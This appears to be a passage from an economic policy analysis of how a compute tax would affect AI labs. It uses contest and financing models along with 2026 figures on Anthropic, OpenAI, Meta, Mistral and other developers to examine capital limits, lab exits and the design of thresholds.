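The episode supports the weak form of the claim for a tax of about 10 or 15 per cent introduced during a shortage. Microsoft's costs rose by about that much across its whole budget, and neither its spending plans nor its building programme visibly shrank within the year. The episode is no guide to the effect of a 50 or 100 per cent tax, because no company's total costs rose by anything close to that.

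The 2026 price rises are a worse guide to a tax's effects after a few years than to its immediate effects. Higher memory prices go to memory makers, who can use the money to build factories, and the shortage eventually ends. A tax sends the money to the government. If the first-quarter price of DRAM was the most that buyers would pay, and DRAM cost no more to make than before, a 95 per cent tax on it would have left buyers paying the same price and memory makers receiving the old one. Purchases that quarter would have been the same, but the makers would have had much less reason to expand, and data centres would have had less memory later.

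TrendForce projected another steep rise in memory prices within months, which gave companies that needed memory a reason to buy at once, as PC makers did. A permanent tax, by contrast, gives nobody a reason to hurry after it takes effect, although announcing it a year ahead would encourage buying before it starts. The memory price rise was also worldwide, so unlike a tax in one country, it gave companies no reason to build elsewhere.

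A fall in memory prices would be a second test. If the companies kept their budgets and bought more hardware, they would be behaving like the labs in the contest model. If they bought the same amount of hardware and spent less, that would be much better evidence that price makes little difference to them, especially if cloud demand were still growing.

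## Limited capital and investors who watch margins

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay for more expensive memory in 2026 because each has a large, profitable business. A lab without such a business needs outside funding. Even if it believes that winning is worth $1 trillion, it may struggle to raise $20 billion, because investors may doubt its chances or doubt that they would get their share of the prize.

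Suppose one of the four labs racing for $1,000 billion can raise only $100 billion, while its rivals can spend as much as they like. In a Tullock contest the rivals then spend about $204 billion each, and the poorer lab has a 14 per cent chance of winning. Spending one more dollar would add about $1.20 to its expected winnings, but it cannot raise any more money.

A compute tax on all four labs does not change those odds as long as the poorer lab can still raise its $100 billion. But the tax may lead investors to offer less. If a 25 per cent tax led them to cut the sum to $80 billion, the lab's chip-hours would fall by 36 per cent instead of 20, and its chance of winning would drop to 11 per cent. The four labs' total spending would fall by only about 1 per cent.

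### Why investors hold back

*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein, 1990) explains why investors may refuse to fund a worthwhile project. In its model, a firm needs outside money in each of two years, and the investor can't check how much the firm has earned.

Suppose the project costs $10 billion a year and earns either $9 billion or $18 billion, with even odds. Its average earnings are $13.5 billion, so the project is worthwhile. But if it lasted only one year, the firm would always claim to have earned $9 billion and keep anything above that. The investor would lose $1 billion either way, so nobody would fund it.

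With two years, the investor can threaten to withhold funding for the second unless the firm hands over $13.5 billion after the first. A firm that earned $18 billion is just willing to pay. It keeps $4.5 billion now and expects another $4.5 billion from the second year, and the total of $9 billion equals what it would keep by lying and losing its funding. A firm that earned $9 billion can't pay, so it closes, although its prospects are as good as they were at the start. On these terms the investor expects to make $0.75 billion.

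If the project becomes 5 per cent more expensive, the investor's expected profit falls to zero, and any further rise ends the funding. The project would still be worthwhile until its cost had risen by 35 per cent. Because the investor gets only part of what the project earns, a cost increase that the firm would willingly pay can stop the project.

AI investors know more than the investor in this model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a research budget is well spent, and they may have little power to change it. At Anthropic, a single share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shareholders who think the company spends too much can sell their shares. They can also refuse to buy the next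 batch, which is the threat in Bolton and Scharfstein's model.

A rival can exploit an investor's threat to withdraw after a bad first year. If the rival cuts its prices and spoils the poorer firm's first year, the investor withdraws even though nothing is wrong with the project. After a compute tax, a rich lab could do the same by not raising its prices.

### Racing against a bigger budget

In 1991 Wolfgang Leininger studied how research budgets affect patent competition between an incumbent monopolist and a challenger. Budgets matter a great deal when rivals take turns raising their spending and know each other's limits. Suppose two firms want a prize worth $1,000 billion, and one has $300 billion to spend and the other $200 billion. If the poorer firm spends anything, the richer one can raise its spending to just over $200 billion, which the poorer can't match, and still make a large profit.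 The poorer firm foresees this and stays out, so the richer one wins for very little.

A uniform compute tax doesn't help the poorer firm, because it cuts the number of chips each firm can buy by the same proportion. When rivals instead have the same budget limit, that limit works like the cap in Che and Gale's lobbying model, where both sides often spend right up to it. A lab that already spends everything it can raise can only pay the tax by buying fewer chips.

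A lab with limited capital may also drop out altogether. Suppose a lab needs $8 billion of compute a year, before tax, to stay at the frontier, and it can raise $10 billion. A 25 per cent tax takes the bill to $10 billion, so at any higher rate the lab leaves the race or falls behind. The common argument predicts a sudden exit like this, but here it happens at the same tax rate whether winning is worth $100 billion or $10,000 billion, unless a bigger prize persuades investors to give the lab more.

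The real limit could be well below 25 per cent. If the lab also has to pay its researchers $1 billion, it can afford a tax of only 12.5 per cent. The limit can also fall quickly. If the compute needed at the frontier triples in a year, to $24 billion, and the lab's budget grows two and a half times, to $25 billion, a tax of just over 4 per cent is enough to push it out of the race.

Whether a tax pushes a poorer lab out of contention depends on how its rivals respond, because the leading labs set the frontier and it moves back if they buy less compute. Suppose every lab keeps its budget fixed when a 25 per cent tax arrives. Each buys a fifth less, and staying level now takes $6.4 billion of compute at the old prices, or $8 billion with the tax. The poorer lab can still afford that, and it could at any other tax rate. It falls behind only if its rivals pay the tax and keep buying as much as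 before, because it doesn't have the money to match them.

### What a tax does to margins

Investors often judge a company by its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Suppose a lab takes in $100 and spends $50 on the compute to serve its customers, for a gross margin of 50 per cent. A 30 per cent tax on compute raises that bill to $65. If the lab leaves its prices alone, its gross profit falls from $50 to $35 and its margin falls to 35 per cent.

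The lab would have to raise prices by 15 per cent to recover the lost dollars and by 30 per cent to restore the margin, assuming that customers kept buying the same amount. Recent prices have fallen instead. OpenAI cut the price of its cheaper models in 2026 and told investors that further cuts were possible, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A tax on every lab would make it easier for all of them to charge more, but a lab with plenty of cash might keep its prices low to gain customers.

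Anthropic's real figures differ from the example. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.38 billion. That leaves 85 per cent of revenue, and a 30 per cent tax on that cost would lower the figure only to 81 per cent.

But Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in all, mostly on training, research and its own use of Claude. A 30 per cent tax on all of it would have cost about $2.7 billion, which is 16 per cent of revenue and more than two thirds of the company's $3.9 billion cash flow in those six months. An investor who looked only at the gross margin would have missed most of that cost.

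Third-quarter results leave even less room for higher costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, or about $1.85 billion. In the second quarter, each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 of revenue. If that ratio held, Anthropic spent about $8 billion on compute in the third quarter, and a 23 per cent tax on that spending would have wiped out its adjusted profit. Without the adjustments, it made a loss of $567 million even before any such tax.

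### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI depends much more heavily on new money. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). Including stock-based pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

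Press reports in September put OpenAI's planned spending on compute at $856 billion to 2030. OpenAI's July presentation, described in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), forecast that the company would pay out $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030. If a 25 per cent tax applied to the whole plan, buying the same amount of compute would require another $214 billion and raise the shortfall to $492 billion. If OpenAI kept its spending at $856 billion, it would buy a fifth less compute.

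Figures from early December are worse for OpenAI. Dina reports that OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* article. If it can spend all of this, and the July forecast still holds for later years, OpenAI needs at least $100 billion more from outside by 2030, even without the tax. With the tax, it would need more than $300 billion.

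These forecasts also depend on sales. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times this year's. But its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its own outlook. If 2027 revenue also fell 20 per cent short and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would lose $21 billion of income, as much as it would lose to a 25 per cent tax on $84 billion of compute. Investors already worried about a revenue shortfall would probably react badly to such a tax.

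Investors had already become more cautious by the autumn. In September, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By the end of October, it was seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026) reports that it had secured $11 billion. Some investors cut their allocations before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

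So investors valued OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars and still hesitated to give it $30 billion. These facts are compatible because a valuation is based on what the last buyers paid for a small share of the company, which is weak evidence of how much more they would buy at that price. The smaller round hadn't visibly slowed OpenAI by December, by which time its forecast of cash burn had risen.

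OpenAI could also raise money by listing on a stock exchange. It filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public, when investors valued it at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). It now hopes to list in 2027, and two investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to do so at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves.

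### Anthropic's offering and its contracts

Anthropic went public first, on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each for a record $81.3 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) puts the company's own proceeds at about $104.8 billion after costs. Anthropic already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and had used less than $10 billion of all the money it had raised.

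Anthropic needs these reserves because it has promised to spend far more. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030. If suppliers passed on a 25 per cent tax, that half would cost about $113 billion more, slightly more than Anthropic received from the offering.

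Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than it has, with about $10.8 billion of future purchases promised at the end of June. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $285 billion by the end of 2030, but it has $450 billion of commitments due by then, so it has to keep growing even without a tax.

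Long contracts weaken the immediate response to a tax, since Anthropic can't buy less of what it has already agreed to buy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80 per cent of an earlier total of $518 billion in computing commitments was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic could get out of the contracts only if Google, Amazon and Microsoft all broke their side of the deal or failed to deliver.

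Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more flexible. Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in January and March 2027. At about $3.1 billion a month, it accounts for more than a third of the $103 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates the five largest contracts will cost each year at full delivery. If a 25 per cent tax applied to all five, Anthropic could hold its spending at $103 billion by giving up a little over half of the SpaceXAI capacity, provided SpaceXAI agreed to a partial cut. Anthropic could therefore keep to the fixed budget of the contest model within months of a tax, despite the long contracts.

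Anthropic lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This is weak evidence that it expects such a tax to hurt it much, because a prospectus has to be thorough, and this one lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages.

Anthropic's share price depends on much besides the cost of chips. Prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 per cent on 5 November. The shares later fell below the offer price, but by early December they were 45 per cent above it. To raise $81.3 billion, a company worth $2 trillion has to sell a stake of about 4 per cent, and one worth $1.2 trillion a stake of nearly 7 per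 cent. A small tax could therefore affect a lab that needs to sell shares in a bad month much more than one that sold them in a good month.

### What shareholders punished in 2026

Large technology companies' share prices moved sharply after they reported results in late July. Meta fell nearly 8 per cent after raising the bottom of its range for capital spending, and Alphabet fell 7.1 per cent after raising its forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Microsoft gained $450 billion in market value in a day, the largest such gain in history, according to NDTV Profit. Investors also welcomed Amazon's results, although it had just added $20 billion to its spending plan.

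Amazon is the most useful of the four cases because it blamed the whole $20 billion on memory prices. Shareholders were pleased despite the higher costs, since its cloud revenue growth had accelerated for a fifth straight quarter. Microsoft had just reported its fastest cloud growth in four years. Meta gave a weak sales forecast and disclosed almost $700 billion of future spending commitments, and shareholders doubted that its spending or Alphabet's had a clear payoff.

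In January, investors had reacted the opposite way to Microsoft and Meta. The National's *Global tech, from Meta to Samsung, not holding back on AI spending* reports that Meta rose 6.6 per cent after announcing plans to spend as much as $135 billion in 2026, while Microsoft fell 6.1 per cent because its cloud business had grown slightly more slowly. Meta's spending plans were only slightly higher in July than in January, so the amount can't explain both reactions. Investors' expectations of what the money would bring explain them better. But share prices respond to a lot of news at once, and the moves of four companies' shares on a few days can't show how much each item mattered.

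A tax would still matter to these shareholders because it lowers the return. Suppose a data centre brings in $1.20 over its life, after other expenses, for every dollar it costs. A 25 per cent tax on the purchase turns a gain of 20 cents into a loss of 5 cents. A data centre that brings in $1.60 would still make 35 cents. Shareholders who care only about returns would object to building the first but accept the tax on the second. Cloud capacity was so short in 2026 that most of the spending probably resembled the second case.

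Even angry shareholders may not change a company's plans. Zuckerberg controls Meta, and three months after its shares fell in July, the company again raised the bottom of its spending range. Meta then asked investors for more money, so their opinion matters more than it did when the company could pay for everything itself.

### Richer parents, suppliers, lenders and states

Limited capital may matter less to AI labs that have sources of money besides ordinary investors. Google's AI lab, for example, belongs to Alphabet, whose search and cloud businesses can pay its bills. But such parent companies have less to spare than they used to. Meta reported negative free cash flow of $2.12 billion for the third quarter, its first negative quarter in over a decade. According to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026), Meta plans to sell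 up to $95 billion of shares, and Alphabet increased its own share offerings to $84.75 billion earlier in the year. A tax would reach these companies when they are already asking for outside money.

Suppliers may invest on easier terms because they get some of the money back. Google and Nvidia each put $10 billion into Anthropic alongside its offering, and AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC put in smaller sums. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, and half the price of a chip is profit, the chipmaker gets $5 billion back, so its shares cost it only $5 billion. With a 25 per cent tax on chips, the lab's $10 billion buys $8 billion of chips, and the chipmaker gets back $4 billion.

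That advantage exists only if the chipmaker couldn't have sold the same chips to somebody else. In a shortage, it could have sold them elsewhere, so suppliers have more reason to support a struggling lab when chips are plentiful. Some of the money also wasn't new, since Google and AMD bought shares partly to meet earlier commitments.

Lenders who can repossess the chips don't need to believe in the prize. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy AI chips and servers and lease them to SpaceX, in a deal with about $40 billion of principal payments. Leasing lets a racer spread a tax on chips over several years, but it still has to pay the tax, with interest. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields around 8.5 per cent, so borrowing $10 billion at that rate would cost it about $850 million a year. OpenAI has no rating from the major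 agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive.

Governments can be more patient than any of these, since they may want a lab to succeed for reasons other than profit. Investors from the United Arab Emirates are leading OpenAI's latest round, and MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund, had already invested in the company. A state that wants its own lab to win could also refund the tax, leaving that lab's chip purchases unchanged. But the $30 billion round shrank even with Emirati backing, so this money has limits too.

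### How much room each racer has

The table shows what a 25 per cent compute tax would cost four companies if they bought the same quantities and bore the whole tax themselves. For Alphabet and Meta, it assumes that two thirds of capital spending goes on chips and other short-lived equipment, the same share as at Microsoft.

| Company | Cost of the tax | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $33 billion a year | Revenue of about $480 billion a year |
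| Meta | About $24 billion a year | $82 billion in cash and securities, and up to $95 billion from selling shares |
| Anthropic | About $113 billion to 2030 | About $237 billion, counting the share offering |
| OpenAI | About $214 billion to 2030 | More than $130 billion, less than its planned losses |

Alphabet can most easily absorb higher costs, because it could pay them out of revenue and its cloud customers would probably bear part of them. Microsoft and Amazon are in much the same position. Meta sells little computing power to others, so it could pass on less of the cost. It could pay for about seven years from its savings and new shares if it spent them on nothing else, but it would have to justify the wait for returns to its shareholders.

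Anthropic could afford the tax for some time. Paying it in full would use up nearly half of its reserves, but it could save most of that money by giving up capacity it is free to cancel. OpenAI is the least able to afford the tax. To keep its planned compute, it would have to raise another $214 billion from investors who have just hesitated over $30 billion, so a 25 per cent tax would probably make it buy less compute.

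## The labs most exposed to higher costs

Second-tier labs such as France's Mistral, which train their own large models but trail the leaders in capability, money or both, pay for the same chips out of much smaller budgets. Mistral completed the largest equity round of any European technology company, and the $30 billion that OpenAI struggled to raise in 2026 is more than eight times that amount.

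### Money in late 2026

In September, Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion), partly to expand its computing power for training. Anthropic spent that much on compute every ten weeks in the first half of the year. Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* reports that Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion this year. Anthropic took in $1 billion every six days in the third quarter. According to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026), Mistral has also committed €1.2 billion to a data centre in Sweden and borrowed $830 million for another outside Paris. It must service that debt whatever happens to the price of chips.

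Mistral has some protection because many of its customers want a supplier that neither Washington nor Beijing controls, and they may accept higher prices. But they also expect better models every year, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says the company can guarantee this only by continuing to train its own. Mistral is racing partly to keep a regional market, which it could do without reaching the frontier first.

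Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses and governments, had raised about $1.6 billion before 2026, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. It is now merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. The retail group that owns Lidl is putting in $600 million, and Germany's government plans to be an anchor customer. ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026) reports that a consortium backed by the Canadian government may add $3 billion. With that much public support, political decisions may matter as much to Cohere as the price of chips.

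Some newer start-ups have plenty of money and almost no income. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that *The Economist* counted 29 research labs founded over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion, or about $800 million each on average. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. The best-known, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $8 billion and says its only product will be a safe superintelligence.

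A tax on compute would not immediately drive out a lab that has no customers. If the lab has $8 billion and spends $2 billion a year on compute, its money lasts four years. With a 25 per cent tax, it could keep buying the same amount of compute for 3.2 years, or buy a fifth less for four. But it has no customers to share the cost, so its survival depends on whether investors fund it again.

It is harder to judge how exposed Chinese developers are. Mensch said his new money would give Mistral computing power "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have", according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. He was promoting his company, but if he is roughly right, those labs operate on billions of dollars, not hundreds of billions. Some belong to rich companies such as Alibaba, and others are start-ups that a price rise would affect sooner. An American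 tax on using compute wouldn't apply to data centres in China. American export controls already restrict which chips these labs can buy, so a shortage of chips may limit them more than a shortage of money.

Labs inside rich companies can absorb higher costs most easily, though their parent companies can still decide to stop. Shivam's *AI in 2026* reports that Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its future models on Google's Gemini models, after delays to its own AI plans. Apple could have afforded to continue with those plans, so high costs alone can't explain its decision. Microsoft and Amazon expanded their own models in the same year.

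The labs most exposed to a sudden cost are start-ups that compete directly with the leaders without the backing of a rich parent company or a government. Several had left the race by 2026.

### Why labs left

Many of them left through the same kind of deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and pays to license its technology. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* counted at least six such deals since early 2024.

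Adept, which was building general-purpose AI agents, offers the clearest evidence that money was the problem. Amazon hired its founders in 2024. According to GeekWire, Adept said that pursuing both general intelligence and a business product would have required "significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". But if its models were falling behind, Adept would also have had reason not to say so.

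Character.AI, which let users chat with invented characters, gave two reasons for abandoning its own large models. Its interim chief executive said training had become "insanely expensive" and hard to finance "on even a very large start-up budget" (Lazzaro, 2024, *Big AI thins out the competition*). Two months earlier, the company had emphasised in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, that many more ready-made models were now available, so it could use other companies' models and spend more on its product.

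The two reasons are compatible, because a lab will stop building models when building them costs too much compared with renting. Character.AI had also just lost its founders and about 30 researchers to Google. That loss may have mattered as much as the cost, or the cost may have been why the founders were willing to leave.

The evidence on Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, is more mixed. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its team and agreed to pay $650 million for its technology. Fortune (2024) reports that Pi had millions of weekly users, which was apparently not enough in a crowded and expensive field. Inflection AI's *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot* describes how hard Pi was to run cheaply. The company removed Pi from WhatsApp and other services to save money, but its most loyal users moved to Inflection's own apps and started talking to Pi aloud. People talk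 more than they type, so costs stayed high. Nvidia's chips were also scarce. A lab with a popular free product can't easily cut the cost of serving its users.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Inflection was "not a strong competitor" to the main consumer chatbots, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA clears Microsoft and Inflection AI transaction*. A weak market position and high costs make each other worse, because a company whose chatbot brings in little revenue can't pay for its own chips.

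Aleph Alpha, which stopped trying to match the leading models in 2024, is the case that cost explains least. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, blamed the cost of competing on computing power and said that a European language model on its own "doesn't justify the investment". In *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement*, Bergen (2024) found other causes too. People close to the company complained of slow decisions, and German newspapers reported product delays and senior staff leaving. The company forecast €5.9 million in sales for 2023 but made less than €1 million.

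Aleph Alpha also had less money than it had suggested. It announced a round of more than $500 million, but €300 million of that was a research grant spread over ten years, and only €110 million was equity. Mistral raised €385 million a month later, kept releasing models and stayed in the race. That suggests management and product made a difference, although Mistral also had more money it could spend freely.

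High costs played some part in all four exits, but no tax or fee caused them. The cost of staying at the frontier rose mainly because the leaders were using more compute. Under a uniform tax, by contrast, keeping up with the leaders would cost no more than before if they kept their budgets fixed and bought less compute. The exits show how a spending race pushes out weaker labs, but they are weak evidence of what a uniform tax would do.

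Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 protection in October 2026, but it had left the frontier race two years earlier. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of the cost of computing power and AI specialists. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it without enough cash. Kentucky and Pennsylvania had sued it, and it and Google had agreed to settle several lawsuits by families whose teenage children had killed or harmed themselves.

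Liability helped close Character.AI, but its claimants may recover little. The company estimated its assets at $50 million to $100 million, and Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's technology. As Shavell argued about firms with few assets, the company can lose no more than it has, however much harm the courts find.

### Where the staff, chips and customers went

Most of the key researchers went to larger competitors. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring* reports the regulator's view that Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team. Within months, Inflection's former chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, was overseeing a Microsoft model large enough to compete with those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Holmes's *Meet MAI-1*. Inflection's exit therefore replaced a weak lab with a new one inside a very rich company.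 Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer now co-leads Google's work on Gemini, according to Fortune (2026).

A leader that hires a weaker lab's staff can speed up even if the race as a whole slows. In the earlier race between two leaders and a weaker third lab, the leaders' effort barely changed when the weaker lab left. If one leader instead hires the weaker lab's researchers and can then do the same work for 3 per cent less, its effort rises by 3.4 per cent, although the three labs' total effort falls by 3.6 per cent.

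Chips are harder to trace. When a lab stops renting chips, they go back to the cloud provider, and in a shortage another customer takes them, so the total in use doesn't fall. Microsoft, which hired Inflection's staff, was also its cloud provider. But second-tier labs have few chips compared with the leaders, so a leader that took over those chips would gain little.

Customers have spread across more companies than researchers have. Aleph Alpha's contracts with the German digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg were a major attraction for Cohere, and the state's system already ran partly on one of Mistral's models. Character.AI kept its users but served them with outside models. A government that wants a European supplier won't necessarily turn to OpenAI when a European lab gives up.

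### Does a smaller field race less?

In Gan's scenario, two labs go more slowly than three, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that a crowded race can be the more dangerous one. Both results can be cited in favor of having fewer racers, but they concern labs that are equal or nearly so. Losing one of three leaders changes the race for the other two, while the eighth lab in the field might drop out without changing anything.

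Opponents of consolidation worry more about who holds power afterwards. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics fear a slowdown among the largest companies would entrench them just as many others were trying to catch up. A letter to American competition authorities, published by Senator Wyden's office, makes a similar complaint about hiring deals. Amazon hired Adept's staff while holding a $4 billion stake in Anthropic, one of Adept's competitors, and avoided the filings a merger would have required.

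Both groups could be right, because entrenched leaders can still race hard against each other. The CMA's finding weakens both arguments in Inflection's case. If Inflection wasn't a strong competitor, its disappearance did little to harm competition or to relieve the pressure on anyone else.

If weaker labs closed, the leaders could spend more. Several second-tier and Chinese labs make open-weight models, which accounted for more than a third of business use in a September survey of 200 companies, up from 23 per cent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026). If the makers of these models closed, the leaders could charge more. In the earlier example, where a chip-hour costs $2 and earns 50 cents from customers, raising those earnings to 60 cents leads each of the four labs to buy 7 per cent more chip-hours.

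Removing weak labs could slow the frontier, mainly because some of them may become strong. In October 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked investors not to back Anthropic or xAI, as Lazzaro recounts. Two years later, Anthropic was preparing the largest share offering in history. A heavy fixed cost in 2023 might have removed one of today's leaders while it was still small, leaving OpenAI with one fewer close rival. But nobody could have known in advance which small labs would become leaders, and a measure that removed all of them would also have removed those that were no threat to anyone.

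Removing today's second-tier labs would probably do little to slow frontier progress over the next year or two, and the leading labs could cancel out even that small effect by hiring the staff of the closed labs. Over a longer period, the removals might reduce the number of leading labs. To slow progress in the near term, a government has to change what the leading labs do.

### Fees, percentages and thresholds

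A measure's design largely determines which labs it affects. The table shows the cost of four measures to three hypothetical labs, as a share of each lab's compute bill, before the labs change what they buy. The leader spends $20 billion a year on compute, the second-tier lab spends $1.5 billion and has revenue of $1 billion, and the start-up spends $500 million and sells nothing.

| Measure | Leader | Second-tier lab | Start-up |
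|---|---|---|---|
| Licence fee of $100 million | 0.5 per cent | 7 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 25 per cent tax on all compute | 25 per cent | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 25 per cent tax on spending above $1 billion | 24 per cent | 8 per cent | Nothing |
| 25 per cent tax, with an exemption for revenue below $500 million | 25 per cent | 25 per cent | Nothing |

The licence fee is the worst choice for slowing the frontier, since it costs the leader almost nothing and doesn't change the price of its next chip. The tax on spending above $1 billion burdens weaker labs least while still making the leader's next chip cost 25 per cent more. That works only if the first $1 billion stays untaxed for every lab. If a lab that passed $1 billion owed tax on its whole bill, it would owe $250 million as soon as it crossed that line, which is the threshold problem that Faivre and Cen warned about.

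Exempting a weak lab altogether needn't weaken a tax's effect on the leaders. In the race between two leaders and a weaker third lab, a 25 per cent tax on all three cuts everyone's effort by 20 per cent. If the third lab is exempt, each leader cuts its effort by 22 per cent, because the third lab competes harder and makes the leaders less likely to win. Total effort falls by only 12 per cent, since the third lab nearly triples its own. The exemption therefore does no harm if the government cares about the most advanced systems, but it gives up two fifths of the reduction if the government cares about total chip use.

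Recent AI laws mostly impose fixed duties, and several spare small developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. Mistral could cross that threshold within a year or so, and would then face the heavier duties if it also trained a large enough model.

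These laws cost the leaders very little. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Alphabet takes in every minute. The European Union's AI Act sets a higher limit for developers of general-purpose models, 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. This limit is harsher for small firms. For a company with €20 million in revenue, about what Aleph Alpha had in 2024, €15 million is three quarters of a year's sales, though regulators must keep actual fines proportionate.

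A revenue threshold also misses well-funded start-ups. A lab with $8 billion in the bank and no product falls below the $500 million threshold however large a model it trains, while a lab with the same computing power inside Microsoft is above it because it counts as part of Microsoft. A threshold based on compute would cover both labs, and one based on compute spending would be easier to combine with a tax. Neither would cover a company that sells chatbots built on other developers' models, as Character.AI did after 2024, unless its spending on serving users also counted.
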